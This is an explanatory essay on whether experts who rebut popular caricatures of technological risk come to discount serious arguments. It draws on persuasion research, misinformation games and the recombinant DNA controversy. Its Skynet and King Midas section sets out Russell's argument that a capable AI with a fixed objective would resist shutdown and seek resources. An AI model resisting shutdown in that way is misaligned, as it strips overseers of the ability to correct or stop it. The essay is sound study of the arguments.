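# Does rebutting popular caricatures lead experts to discount serious arguments about risk?

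## The hypothesis, and when discounting an argument is a mistake

People who research, build or operate a technology often face crude questions about its dangers. Reporters ask AI researchers about killer robots, and nanotechnologists had to answer questions about "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the planet. An expert can usually rebut a fear like that in a sentence or two, and may do so many times over a career. Some observers suspect that after years of rebutting the crude version, the expert becomes too quick to dismiss a careful version of the same concern.

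The carry-over hypothesis, as it is called here for want of a settled name, is that rebutting caricatures causes practitioners to discount serious arguments more than the evidence warrants. A practitioner is anyone who researches, builds or operates the technology in question. A caricature is a crude popular version of a concern, which practitioners can easily refute. A serious argument is a version with stated premises and a mechanism, put forward by people who know the technology.

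No study seems to have tested the hypothesis as a whole. The evidence that bears on it is scattered across persuasion experiments, the record of four older controversies (recombinant DNA, nuclear power in Japan, nanotechnology and climate science), and surveys and interviews of AI researchers. Most of it bears on only one part of the hypothesis, which breaks down into four claims:

1. Practitioners mostly meet caricatures and seldom meet serious arguments.
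2. Rebutting caricatures changes the practitioner, for instance by leaving a stock reply or a low opinion of people who worry.
3. The change extends to serious arguments, so that the practitioner judges them more harshly than a similar person who had never done the rebutting.
4. The resulting discount is unwarranted.

All of these have to hold, and any one could fail while the others held. A practitioner might hear only caricatures and be unaffected by them. Another might lose all patience with film plots and still read a technical paper fairly. A third might discount the serious argument heavily and be right to, either because the argument is bad or because a long run of bad arguments is a sign that no good one exists. That last inference is sound under some conditions.

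### Skynet and King Midas

The standard caricature in AI comes from the film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence company builds a computer network called Skynet for the US military. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to shut it down, it concludes that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. An AI researcher can easily reply that nobody knows how to build a conscious machine and that ordinary software has nothing like a grudge.

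Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, makes much the same reply. He told Danny Fortson in an interview for The Times of London that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea where to start. He also refuses interviews until the journalist agrees not to illustrate the piece with a Terminator. Yet Russell thinks that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and his argument doesn't assume that the AI is conscious or malicious. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported that he was still warning of extinction in February 2026.

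The argument starts from the way engineers build AI systems. Under what Russell calls the standard model, people specify a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, argues that people cannot write the objective down completely and correctly. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained why omissions are dangerous. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, a system that optimizes the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens when giving up some of an unlisted quantity yields even slightly more of a listed one, because the trade keeps raising the score until the unlisted quantity hits a limit. The word "often" is needed because the optimization does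 not affect a variable that has no connection to the listed ones.

In one of Russell's examples, people ask a very capable system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that quickly restores the water's pH, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone suffocates because the objective included pH but not oxygen. The alignment problem is the general difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend and not a flawed statement of it. Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and family to gold. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, a household robot that has to make a high-protein dinner finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

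A flawed objective would matter much less if people could always notice the flaw and switch the machine off. The argument therefore needs a further step, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of computing digits of pi will both fail if somebody turns them off, and both will do better with more computers. So a sufficiently capable planner has a reason to prevent its own shutdown whatever its goal is, even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it. Russell credits the substantial arguments in this area to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case at length.

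The film and the argument therefore both describe a machine that will not let people switch it off, and a hurried listener could easily mistake one for the other. But Skynet resists because it regards people as enemies, while Russell's machine resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. The usual answer to Skynet, that engineers will not build emotions into their machines, does not rebut Russell's argument. To defeat that argument, a critic has to challenge one of its assumptions, which are that the machine is general and very capable, that its objective stays fixed, and that people fail to correct it in time.

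Caricature and serious argument are not always so easy to separate in practice. Russell was also behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down students and politicians, and Fortson found the no-Terminator rule a little ironic for that reason. The film is about autonomous weapons, which are a separate worry from misspecified objectives. But if a practitioner saw it and came to associate Russell with killer robots, Russell would be partly responsible.

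Russell wrote his 2014 piece as a reply in an Edge.org discussion about "the myth of AI". He granted that many arguments for danger had been unconvincing, including some that extrapolated from the growth of computing power and some that relied on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He complained that many contributors seemed to be answering those arguments and ignoring the better ones. This practitioner's report is very close to the hypothesis but not the same, because people can answer weak arguments without having become any worse at judging better ones.

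### The cowpox of doubt

In *The Cowpox of Doubt*, an essay from the same year, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worried that answering bad arguments makes people worse at judging good ones. The title refers to vaccination, in which exposure to cowpox, a mild disease, protects a person against smallpox. Alexander was writing about people who make a hobby of refuting creationists, homeopaths and believers in a faked moon landing, for an audience that already agrees. These debunkers were never tempted by the beliefs they refute. He feared they learn that false beliefs are obvious and that anyone who asks for an open mind is a crank or a shill, and then apply that lesson to disputes where it is wrong.

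Alexander gives the example of a Christian who is told that the story of Jesus is a copy of the myth of Mithras. The Christian opens a history book, finds that this is untrue, and listens to the next argument for atheism with less patience, however good it is. Alexander borrowed the idea from psychology, where "inoculation" means becoming resistant to a strong argument after meeting and refuting a weak one.

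He added a second mechanism, which gets less attention and may fit practitioners better. People who argue against an easy opponent can reason badly without being corrected. Dozens of studies, including some large randomized trials, have found that homeopathy works, and the case against it rests on subtler points about the quality of that evidence. Debunkers often say that no such study exists, and nobody corrects them because their conclusion is right. Similarly, a researcher might tell a reporter that a machine would never resist shutdown because it has no feelings. That reply is good enough against Skynet, and nothing in the exchange shows that it fails against other arguments.

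Alexander's essay offers no data and is not about experts or technology. He doubted that reading about lizard people would harm anyone's ability to compare two theories in cosmology, and expected the harm to come when a person has to doubt something that everyone around them believes. A practitioner asking whether their own field is dangerous seems closer to the second case, but unlike hobby debunkers, practitioners have the training to follow a technical argument.

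A looser version of the idea is that watching films is enough to make people dismissive, even if nobody rebuts them. Air Mail, a magazine, observed that few people had listened to the warnings Russell had been giving since the 1990s. It guessed that Hollywood might have lulled the public into treating runaway machine intelligence as science fiction, and also that people might have had no room for another threat. A finding that films make people dismissive would be little evidence of whether refuting the films has any further effect.

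### When weak arguments count against a claim

If a practitioner has heard ten arguments that their technology is dangerous, and all ten were weak, how much that should lower their estimate of the danger depends almost entirely on where the arguments came from.

Let the practitioner start with a probability of 30% that the risk is real. If it is not real, every argument for it will be weak. If it is real, some of the arguments in circulation will be strong, and each argument the practitioner meets has a probability *s* of being one of those. Ten weak arguments in a row then have probability (1 − *s*)¹⁰ if the risk is real, and probability 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

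P(real, after ten weak arguments) = 0.3(1 − *s*)¹⁰ / [0.3(1 − *s*)¹⁰ + 0.7]

Suppose the practitioner drew the ten arguments from expert writing, where three in ten would be strong if the risk were real, so *s* is 0.3. The estimate then falls from 30% to about 1%. This large drop is justified, because ten expert arguments would be unlikely to all be weak if the risk were real.

If the ten weak arguments came instead from popular talk, such as films, headlines and questions after a public lecture, *s* would be more like 0.01, because strong arguments rarely appear there even when they exist. The estimate would then fall only to about 28%. It would take about 355 weak arguments from popular talk to lower it as much as ten from expert writing. If *s* were zero, because popular talk is equally bad whether or not a risk is real, no number of weak arguments would move the estimate from 30%.

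The mistake is to treat the popular sample as if it were the expert one. A practitioner who does this arrives at 1% when the evidence supports 28%, even if every step after the choice of *s* is correct. Hearing a good argument doesn't fully correct the error's effect. In a slightly modified model, false risks can also produce strong-looking arguments, at a tenth of the rate that real risks do. If the practitioner hears the same ten weak arguments from popular talk and then one strong one, the right value of *s* gives an estimate of about 80%, while the mistaken value gives about 14%, even though the strong argument has the same weight in both cases.

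These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *s* for any real technology. The model also assumes that the arguments are independent, which popular ones rarely are. Ten questions about the Terminator are closer to one argument repeated by ten people, and a single weak argument lowers the estimate only from 30% to 23%, even at the expert value of *s*. So the practitioner can err both by misjudging the source and by counting repetitions as new evidence. The model does show that a practitioner's low estimate cannot settle the fourth claim of the carry-over hypothesis without knowing which arguments they had looked for, and where.

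Psychologists have studied the sound version of this inference as "faint praise". If a letter of reference says only that a candidate is polite and punctual, most readers think less of the candidate. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) explain this as an inference from critical missing evidence, since the referee would have mentioned something better if they could. They had tested the idea in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), where 95 Cardiff undergraduates read an application from a pupil called James to study mathematics at university and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. Ratings fell when this remark came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for two years, but did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. In another group,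 who first read the teacher's warm praise of James's mathematical ability, the remark raised the ratings.

The reason for these results is that silence about James's mathematics counts against him only if the referee is more likely to mention the subject when James is good at it than when he is not. A teacher meets that condition, but a tutor who barely knows him mostly does not. The experiment found a modest difference between teacher and tutor that was significant only on a one-tailed test, so it would be weak support on its own.

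A larger study, *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), had a similar result. It used a game in which two contestants could see five sticks and a judge could not. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks were long on average, the other if the judge decided that they were short, and each could reveal a single stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, and then played the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a stick that only weakly favoured the contestant's side, they moved against that side, to an average of 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third did not expect the strongest stick first, and their average after seeing the same weak evidence was 50.

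A weak argument is evidence against a claim when it comes from someone who knows the case for it and is trying to make that case as well as possible. A weak argument in a film doesn't give a practitioner this evidence, because the screenwriter meets neither condition. Screenwriters pick the version of a danger that will fill a cinema, even if a journal contains a better argument. A worried member of the public may be sincere but usually hasn't seen the other arguments. A weak paper by Russell or Bostrom, however, would count against their position.

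Research on selection neglect gives some reason to think that many practitioners would not keep these sources apart. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed the numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others to make three if there were too few, and held back the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

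In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two more were hidden. Anyone who guessed "above" could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100 and so averaged about 70, which makes 110 the best estimate. The visible numbers alone average 130. A control group, which saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a mean estimate of 109.8. The group with the filtered numbers gave a mean estimate of 119.4. Some participants in that group corrected for the filter almost perfectly, while others averaged only the numbers they saw.

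In Enke's follow-up experiments, telling participants the true answer after each round did not reduce the error, and making the arithmetic harder increased it. A short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that many people don't think of the missing items at all, which is different from being unable to allow for them. Like Enke's participants, who knew the rule, an AI researcher who knows that films are fiction might still form an impression of "the case for AI risk" by averaging the versions that reached them.

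That extrapolates from numbers to arguments and from laboratory participants to specialists, and either step could fail. It also supports a somewhat different explanation from the carry-over hypothesis, because selection neglect requires only that practitioners hear a skewed sample of arguments, whether or not they rebut them. If neglect is the whole mechanism, reminding practitioners that there are arguments they haven't heard should shrink the discount considerably. A reminder should have much less effect if years of rebuttal have left a habit or a settled contempt.

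### Other explanations for the same doubt

A practitioner may dismiss a serious argument for reasons unrelated to caricatures. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies the kinds of skepticism about AI risk, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. His catalogue is useful, but it assumes that the skepticism is a mistake to be corrected, which the carry-over hypothesis has to show. Four explanations in particular compete with carry-over in every case, and the simplest is that the practitioner has understood the argument and thinks it is wrong.

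The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, holds that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program might understand its effects on people and still not count them as a problem, because its objective does not mention them. Whoever is right, Brooks is disputing a step in the serious argument. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier did something similar in *The Myth Of AI*, the 2014 essay that set off the Edge discussion. He thought that if cheap drones could kill people, it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI program sent them out, because the danger lies in the drones. But the same essay compares belief in superintelligence to a religion with its own end of days, which answers a much cruder argument. An author can therefore reject a serious argument on its merits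 and rebut a caricature in the same essay. The best sign that someone has rejected an argument on its merits is that they can state it in a form its supporters would accept and then name the premise they think is false.

Self-interest is harder to separate from carry-over. Practitioners have salaries, grants and reputations at stake, and they also feel loyalty to their field. A report on the future of AI from a panel of researchers known as AI100 stated that, "unlike in the movies", no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". According to Russell, the report gave no argument for this. He suspects tribalism, an instinct to close ranks when the field is attacked. But the sentence begins by rebutting films and ends by denying a possibility that serious people had raised, so carry-over would explain it equally well. Telling the two apart would require comparing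 practitioners who have the same stake but different histories of public rebuttal, or similar histories but different stakes. Some people also have an interest in the risk being taken seriously. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* records the critics' question of how far to trust people whose livelihoods depend on investing in AI, or on protecting the world from it.

Some practitioners may never have encountered the serious argument. This explanation is similar to the claim that they mostly hear caricatures, and Severin Field, who surveyed AI experts, has suggested that cartoonish versions of the risk explain some of their doubt. But we would expect a researcher who is merely unfamiliar with Russell's argument to take it at its real strength on first reading. If carry-over is the explanation, we would expect a researcher who has spent years rebutting caricatures to keep discounting the argument even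 after reading it carefully.

Expecting superintelligence to be far off can also look like dismissing the argument. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is mostly a remark about timing. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni considered that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Russell had given that answer himself. Someone can fully accept the argument and still expect superintelligence to be far off, and whether the distance justifies inaction depends on how long preparations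 would take. This explanation is also easier to check than the others, because doubt based on distance should fade as the expected date gets closer.

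## Experiments on resisting weak and strong arguments

Since about 1960, psychologists have tested whether people who have refuted one argument are harder to persuade with the next, and have usually found that they are. The carry-over hypothesis also requires this resistance to extend to arguments the person never refuted, and to develop even when the person thought the refuted argument was silly. The experiments give fair support for resistance spreading to new arguments, but much less for resistance developing after someone refutes a silly one.

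### Does the protection extend to new arguments?

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleague Papageorgis published the founding experiments in 1961. They studied "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear them challenged. McGuire compared a person who holds such a belief to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has built up no defences. The experiments tested two treatments that might help people resist a strong attack on the belief. A supportive treatment gives reasons for the belief, while a refutational treatment mentions arguments against it and rebuts them. According to Vogel and Wanke's textbook summary, the refutational treatment gave considerable protection when the attack came, but people who had read only supporting reasons did about as badly as people who had read nothing.

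In that comparison, the attack used the same arguments people had already seen refuted. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, added attacks that used different arguments. His participants were 168 psychology students, and the truisms concerned health: everyone should see a doctor and have a chest X-ray once a year, people should brush their teeth after every meal, and penicillin has almost always been of great benefit. McGuire told the students that he was developing a test of analytic thinking and asked them to underline the main point of each paragraph they read.

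The refutational passages opened with the statements that the belief was obviously true and that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it. One passage on yearly check-ups rebutted the objections that these would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization. The attack that followed either developed those two objections at full strength or argued instead that check-ups would make people hypochondriacs and lead them to ignore symptoms until the next appointment.

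McGuire then measured belief on a scale from 1 to 15. Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. The averages after an attack were as follows.

| What students read before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (none refuted) | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons only | (none refuted) | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
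| Supporting reasons, then refutation | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutation, then supporting reasons | 11.35 | 11.19 |

A refutation on its own prevented nearly all the damage from the arguments it dealt with. It gave almost no protection against new arguments, where students scored 9.96, practically the same as students with no defence. If this were the only experiment, it would count against the carry-over hypothesis, because a practitioner who has rebutted the Skynet scenario and then reads Russell's arguments faces a new argument.

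But two earlier studies had found substantial protection against new arguments. In one, Papageorgis and McGuire reported that refutation made beliefs more resistant to "alternative arguments against the given belief", according to the abstract quoted in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and Prebunking*. McGuire thought timing explained the discrepancy. The earlier studies had left two days or a week between the refutation and the attack, whereas his students went straight from one to the other. He thought a refutation alerts people that their belief can be attacked, and that they then need time to find reasons to hold it. The bottom two rows of the table fit this explanation. Students who got supporting reasons along with the refutation didn't have to find their own, and they resisted new arguments almost as well as old ones.

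Later research mostly supports the broader protection. In a meta-analysis of 54 cases, Banas and Rains (2010) found that inoculation worked better than supportive messages or no treatment, and protected about equally well against refuted arguments and different ones. They did not find the delay McGuire had predicted. Protection was similar immediately and after a moderate interval, then weakened after about two weeks. A practitioner who answers the same question every month would presumably have their resistance renewed regularly, though the experiments inoculated people only once.

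This is the best experimental evidence that rebuttal can affect how people receive arguments they haven't yet heard. But it doesn't directly test the carry-over hypothesis, because nobody in these experiments refuted a ridiculous objection and then met a careful one. The "new" arguments in McGuire's experiment were different from the refuted ones but no better. For example, the objection that yearly check-ups encourage hypochondria is about as serious as the objection that they crowd clinics.

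McGuire also doubted that his findings would hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a motive to collect reasons for it, so he expected supporting reasons to strengthen their resistance more, and refutations less, than they would for a truism. Whether a practitioner's confidence in their own field is a truism or a controversial belief depends on the field and the date. An AI researcher in 1995 could have gone years without hearing a colleague argue that the work might end in catastrophe. In 2026, well-known researchers say so in public, so confidence in the field is controversial and McGuire's theory predicts that refutations will have a weaker effect.

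McGuire's explanation also differs from Alexander's, in which debunkers grow complacent. McGuire thought a refuted argument protects people by worrying them a little. A researcher who laughs at a question about killer robots isn't worried by it and, if McGuire was right, has no reason to prepare for a better argument. But Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance among people who felt more threatened, so worry may matter less than McGuire believed.

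### When the refuted message looks weak

Practitioners generally know that the caricature is a poor argument, but inoculation experiments rarely vary how good the refuted argument seems. Tormala and Petty, in *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty*, describe experiments from 2002 that did. They told undergraduates that their university was considering a comprehensive exam that every student would have to pass to graduate. The students read a message in favour of the exam, wrote counterarguments, and then reported their attitude towards the exam and how certain they were of it.

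All the students who read the message saw the same four arguments: grades would improve, the university would join a national trend, graduates would earn higher starting salaries, and students could compare their scores with those at other universities. Some students believed these were the strongest arguments the university could make. Others believed the researchers had deliberately picked weak ones to see how people reacted to all kinds of arguments. A control group read about something unrelated.

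The message persuaded neither group, and attitudes were about the same in all three conditions, but certainty differed. It averaged 5.10 in the control group and 6.16 among students who thought they had resisted strong arguments. Among those who thought the arguments were weak, it averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the control group. A second experiment found the same pattern, with averages of 4.83 in the control group, 5.39 in the strong-argument group and 4.78 in the weak-argument group.

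Another experiment in the series comes closer to the situation of a practitioner. After the first message and about 15 minutes of an unrelated task, students read a second message supporting the exam, with new arguments. Students who believed they had resisted a weak case the first time changed their attitudes significantly, as much as the control group did, while those who believed they had resisted a strong one barely changed theirs. The two groups had written counterarguments of the same number and quality, so the difference came from what they concluded about their own success. Tormala and Petty explain that resisting a strong attack is a sign that one's view is correct, whereas a weak attack might have failed even against a mistaken view.

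This counts against what seems like the most natural form of the carry-over hypothesis. An AI researcher who rebuts the plot of *The Terminator*, knowing it is only a film, is like the students who thought the arguments were weak. Those students became no more certain, and the next set of arguments persuaded them as much as it persuaded people who had rebutted nothing. In related experiments, refuting a message raised certainty when the source was an expert but not when the source had little expertise. The increase also appeared mainly when people were thinking hard, which a researcher repeating a familiar answer is probably not doing.

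The hypothesis could still hold for some practitioners. The effect on the students depended on how strong they believed the message to be, and that belief came entirely from a label. A practitioner who thinks Skynet is the best case that worried people have would be like the students who were told the message was strong, and would become more certain and harder to persuade after each easy rebuttal. This practitioner would be making the mistake described in the earlier probability example, treating popular arguments as a sample of expert ones. So if Tormala and Petty's result applies to practitioners, carry-over should be concentrated among those who think the caricature is the real argument. A survey could check this by asking researchers to state the strongest argument for risk they know of, before asking how often they answer questions from the public.

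Carry-over may also happen through contempt. As Alexander feared, a practitioner could come to despise the people on the other side without becoming more certain about the question itself. Tormala and Petty's experiments make carry-over through certainty less likely, but they leave contempt untested because they did not measure what the students thought of people who supported the exam.

People can also resist an argument but become less certain of their own view. In a 2003 study of the same exam proposal, a computer program appeared to assess the students' counterarguments and gave them invented feedback. Students told that their counterarguments were weak became less certain of their attitudes, although the attitudes didn't change. Those told that their counterarguments were strong stayed about as certain as before. This has some bearing on Alexander's point that nobody corrects a bad reply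 to a bad argument. A researcher who sees such a reply printed approvingly gets something like the favourable feedback. A colleague who pointed out the flaw might make the researcher less confident, even if the researcher still rejected the serious argument.

Tormala and Petty also mention work by Rucker and Petty in which people who tried and failed to refute a very compelling message became more certain of their new view than people who were persuaded just as much without trying to refute it. If the same holds for practitioners, those who habitually argue back would sometimes be persuaded, and would then hold their new view with unusual certainty.

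### Straw men and the people who hear them

Even if rebutting caricatures in public has no effect on the practitioner who does it, it might leave listeners such as students and colleagues with a low opinion of the serious argument. Research on the straw man, in which a speaker distorts an opponent's view to make it easier to attack, deals with such listeners.

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009) ran one of the first experiments, which Younis (2026) summarises in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*. Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office, one of whom used a straw man in some versions but not in others. Some participants believed that the election was in their own state, and others that it was in a distant one. Over the whole sample, the straw man didn't affect which candidate people preferred. It helped the candidate who used it when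 the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when it was in the participants' own state. With relevance held constant, it also worked better on people who like to settle on an opinion quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man persuades mainly those who aren't disposed to examine the message carefully.

Practitioners have a personal stake in whether their field is dangerous, so this evidence suggests that a colleague's straw man should not sway them much. But high stakes lead people to examine an argument carefully only if they pay attention to it, and a researcher may treat a conference panelist's remark about Hollywood robots as entertainment.

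Younis ran three experiments, each with 200 people, who read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. One speaker gave two reasons for the first charity. The other speaker restated those reasons accurately, distorted them, or ignored them, and then gave the same argument for the second charity in every version. Compared with an accurate restatement, distorting the reasons made the speaker seem less trustworthy, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and the reply seem less reasonable, by 0.74 points. But it did not change how persuasive people found the speaker or which charity they would choose. People apparently noticed the unfairness and still judged the argument for the second charity separately, as someone defending practitioners would hope. Less reassuringly, speakers who restated the reasons accurately earned no more trust than those who ignored them.

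However, a practitioner's rebuttal often doesn't distort anyone's argument. If a reporter asks whether robots will come to hate people, "no" is an accurate answer. It becomes misleading when the practitioner presents it as an answer to everyone who worries about AI. Younis cites the philosophers Aikin and Casey, who describe a related move, the "weak man", in which the speaker picks out the weakest argument that opponents have actually made. Younis's experiments tested distortion, not selection. Listeners may find selection harder to notice, since every statement in a weak-man reply can be true.

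There is some evidence that distorting a position misleads listeners about what the other side thinks. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020) had some people read a political party's own message on the environment or immigration, while others read the same message together with a rival party's distortion of it. The distortion shifted where people thought the party stood, even among the party's own supporters and even though everyone had the original text. A young researcher who has never read Russell and hears a senior colleague mock the idea of evil robots has no original to compare, and could end up thinking that Russell believes in evil robots. This would explain some dismissals of the serious argument without any carry-over in the person who did the rebutting, and reading Russell should correct the misunderstanding.

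### Better judgment or general distrust

Resisting an argument is not necessarily a mistake. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the attacks as propaganda, without regard to the evidence, so those who resisted were right to do so. To find out whether practice on bad material makes people unfair to good material, researchers have to test how people respond to both. Misinformation researchers have done this, and their results have led to a long dispute.

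Most of this research concerns *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players about six common techniques for spreading misinformation. *Good News about Bad News* reported that the game increased people's confidence and their resistance to fake news. In similar studies, people usually rated the reliability of true and false items before and after playing, while a control group played something unrelated. If players rate false items as less reliable afterwards, they may have become better at recognising them, or they may have become more suspicious of everything.

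Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Let *H* be the share of true items that a person accepts and *F* the share of false items that the person accepts. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve, then

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d′* means that a person is better at telling true from false, and a higher *c* means that they are more reluctant to accept any item. Suppose that someone accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones before playing a game, and 63% and 23% afterward. Acceptance fell by 17 points for both kinds of item, and *d′* is about 1.1 both before and after, so the game made this person more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Researchers who looked only at the false items would report a success.

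Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They used a related method that compares ratings of true and false items over the whole scale, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off for "accepting" an item. They found no improvement in discrimination. *Bad News* mainly made people more reluctant to believe items in general.

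Inoculation researchers responded partly by changing the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that people discern misinformation better when the game comes with feedback exercises. Some studies have also reported that *Bad News* itself improves discernment. In one study, summarised by The Communication Initiative, players rated misinformation as less reliable after the game and got better at telling it apart from real information.

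Such an improvement can depend on which items people see before and after. A study in India reported better discrimination after *Bad News*, but it used one set of headlines before the game and another after it. When researchers repeated the design with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first, they found no significant change in discrimination or bias.

Four research teams have repeated the experiment from *Good News about Bad News* with more true tweets. All four found that the game, *Bad News*, reduced belief in false tweets, as the original study had reported, but also reduced belief in true tweets by the same amount or nearly so. In contrast, Simchon and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to analyze pooled inoculation experiments and reported better discrimination without a general shift towards distrust. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based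 Misinformation Interventions*, a review of these games, describes the matter as unsettled. For *Bad News* without feedback, the four replications seem the best guide because the teams planned in advance to examine true items and all found the same result. Inoculation in general may well do better than this one game.

General distrust is close to what the carry-over hypothesis predicts. The players practised on bad material and then found good material less credible too. The *Bad News* replications are therefore probably the closest this literature comes to showing that the effect can occur. They involve quick ratings of short posts, though, and someone who sees only a tweet has little to go on except a general level of trust, while someone reading a technical paper can check its premises.

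Distrust that spreads can still reduce a reader's mistakes if most of the arguments they meet are false. The invented reader described earlier went from accepting 80% of true items and 40% of false ones to accepting 63% and 23%. If half of the items are true, the reader makes about 30 mistakes per hundred items both before and after. If one in ten is true, the mistakes fall from 38 to 24, but if nine in ten are true, they rise from 22 to about 36. Reporters' questions about killer robots are mostly caricatures, so a practitioner who answers them is right to be hard to persuade. A seminar or a journal has a larger share of good arguments, and the same suspicion there would reject too many of them. These counts treat all mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend when one kind of mistake is ignoring a real danger.

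### Students, short sessions and private replies

Hardly any participants in these experiments resembled practitioners. McGuire used students from an introductory psychology course, and Tormala and Petty used undergraduates who had a personal stake in avoiding an exam. Younis recruited members of the public online, and in the experiment on reasonableness he excluded people who had formally studied argumentation theory. Experts might do better than these participants because they can see where a careful argument differs from a crude one, or worse because they have more practice at finding objections and more reason to want them.

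The exposure was also short. McGuire's students had five minutes for each passage in a single two-hour session, and Tormala and Petty's second message came about a quarter of an hour after the first. Experiments that last one session can't show how the effect changes with repetition over a career. Repetition could lead experts to give the same reply automatically to anything that sounds similar, or the effect could reach its full size after the first few interviews.

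Few of the participants rebutted arguments the way practitioners do. McGuire's students underlined sentences in refutations he had written, and people in the straw man experiments watched others argue. Tormala and Petty's students came closest because they wrote their own counterarguments, but they wrote them only for the researchers. None of the participants had dismissed the opposing view in a newspaper and would have had to take that back in front of colleagues if the second message had convinced them.

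## Recombinant DNA: scientists who raised an alarm and then withdrew it

Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, the molecular biologists who developed recombinant DNA had a public position to defend. In 1974 they announced that their own work might be dangerous. Within about four years, many of them were calling the danger exaggerated. In the meantime they had faced a mayor who talked about Frankenstein and a proposal in Congress to put their field under a federal commission. The case is useful because the same people judged the same hazards before and after the public became frightened.

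### The hazards they named

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. Researchers can use these enzymes to splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. *E. coli* bacteria given this plasmid copy the toad gene as they multiply. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Many laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s.

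The worry began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He intended to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg asked other colleagues, and then postponed the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, through most of the controversy.

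Three years later, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. They reasoned that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA could spread from a laboratory strain to bacteria, people, animals and plants. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signatories of this "Berg letter" included James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

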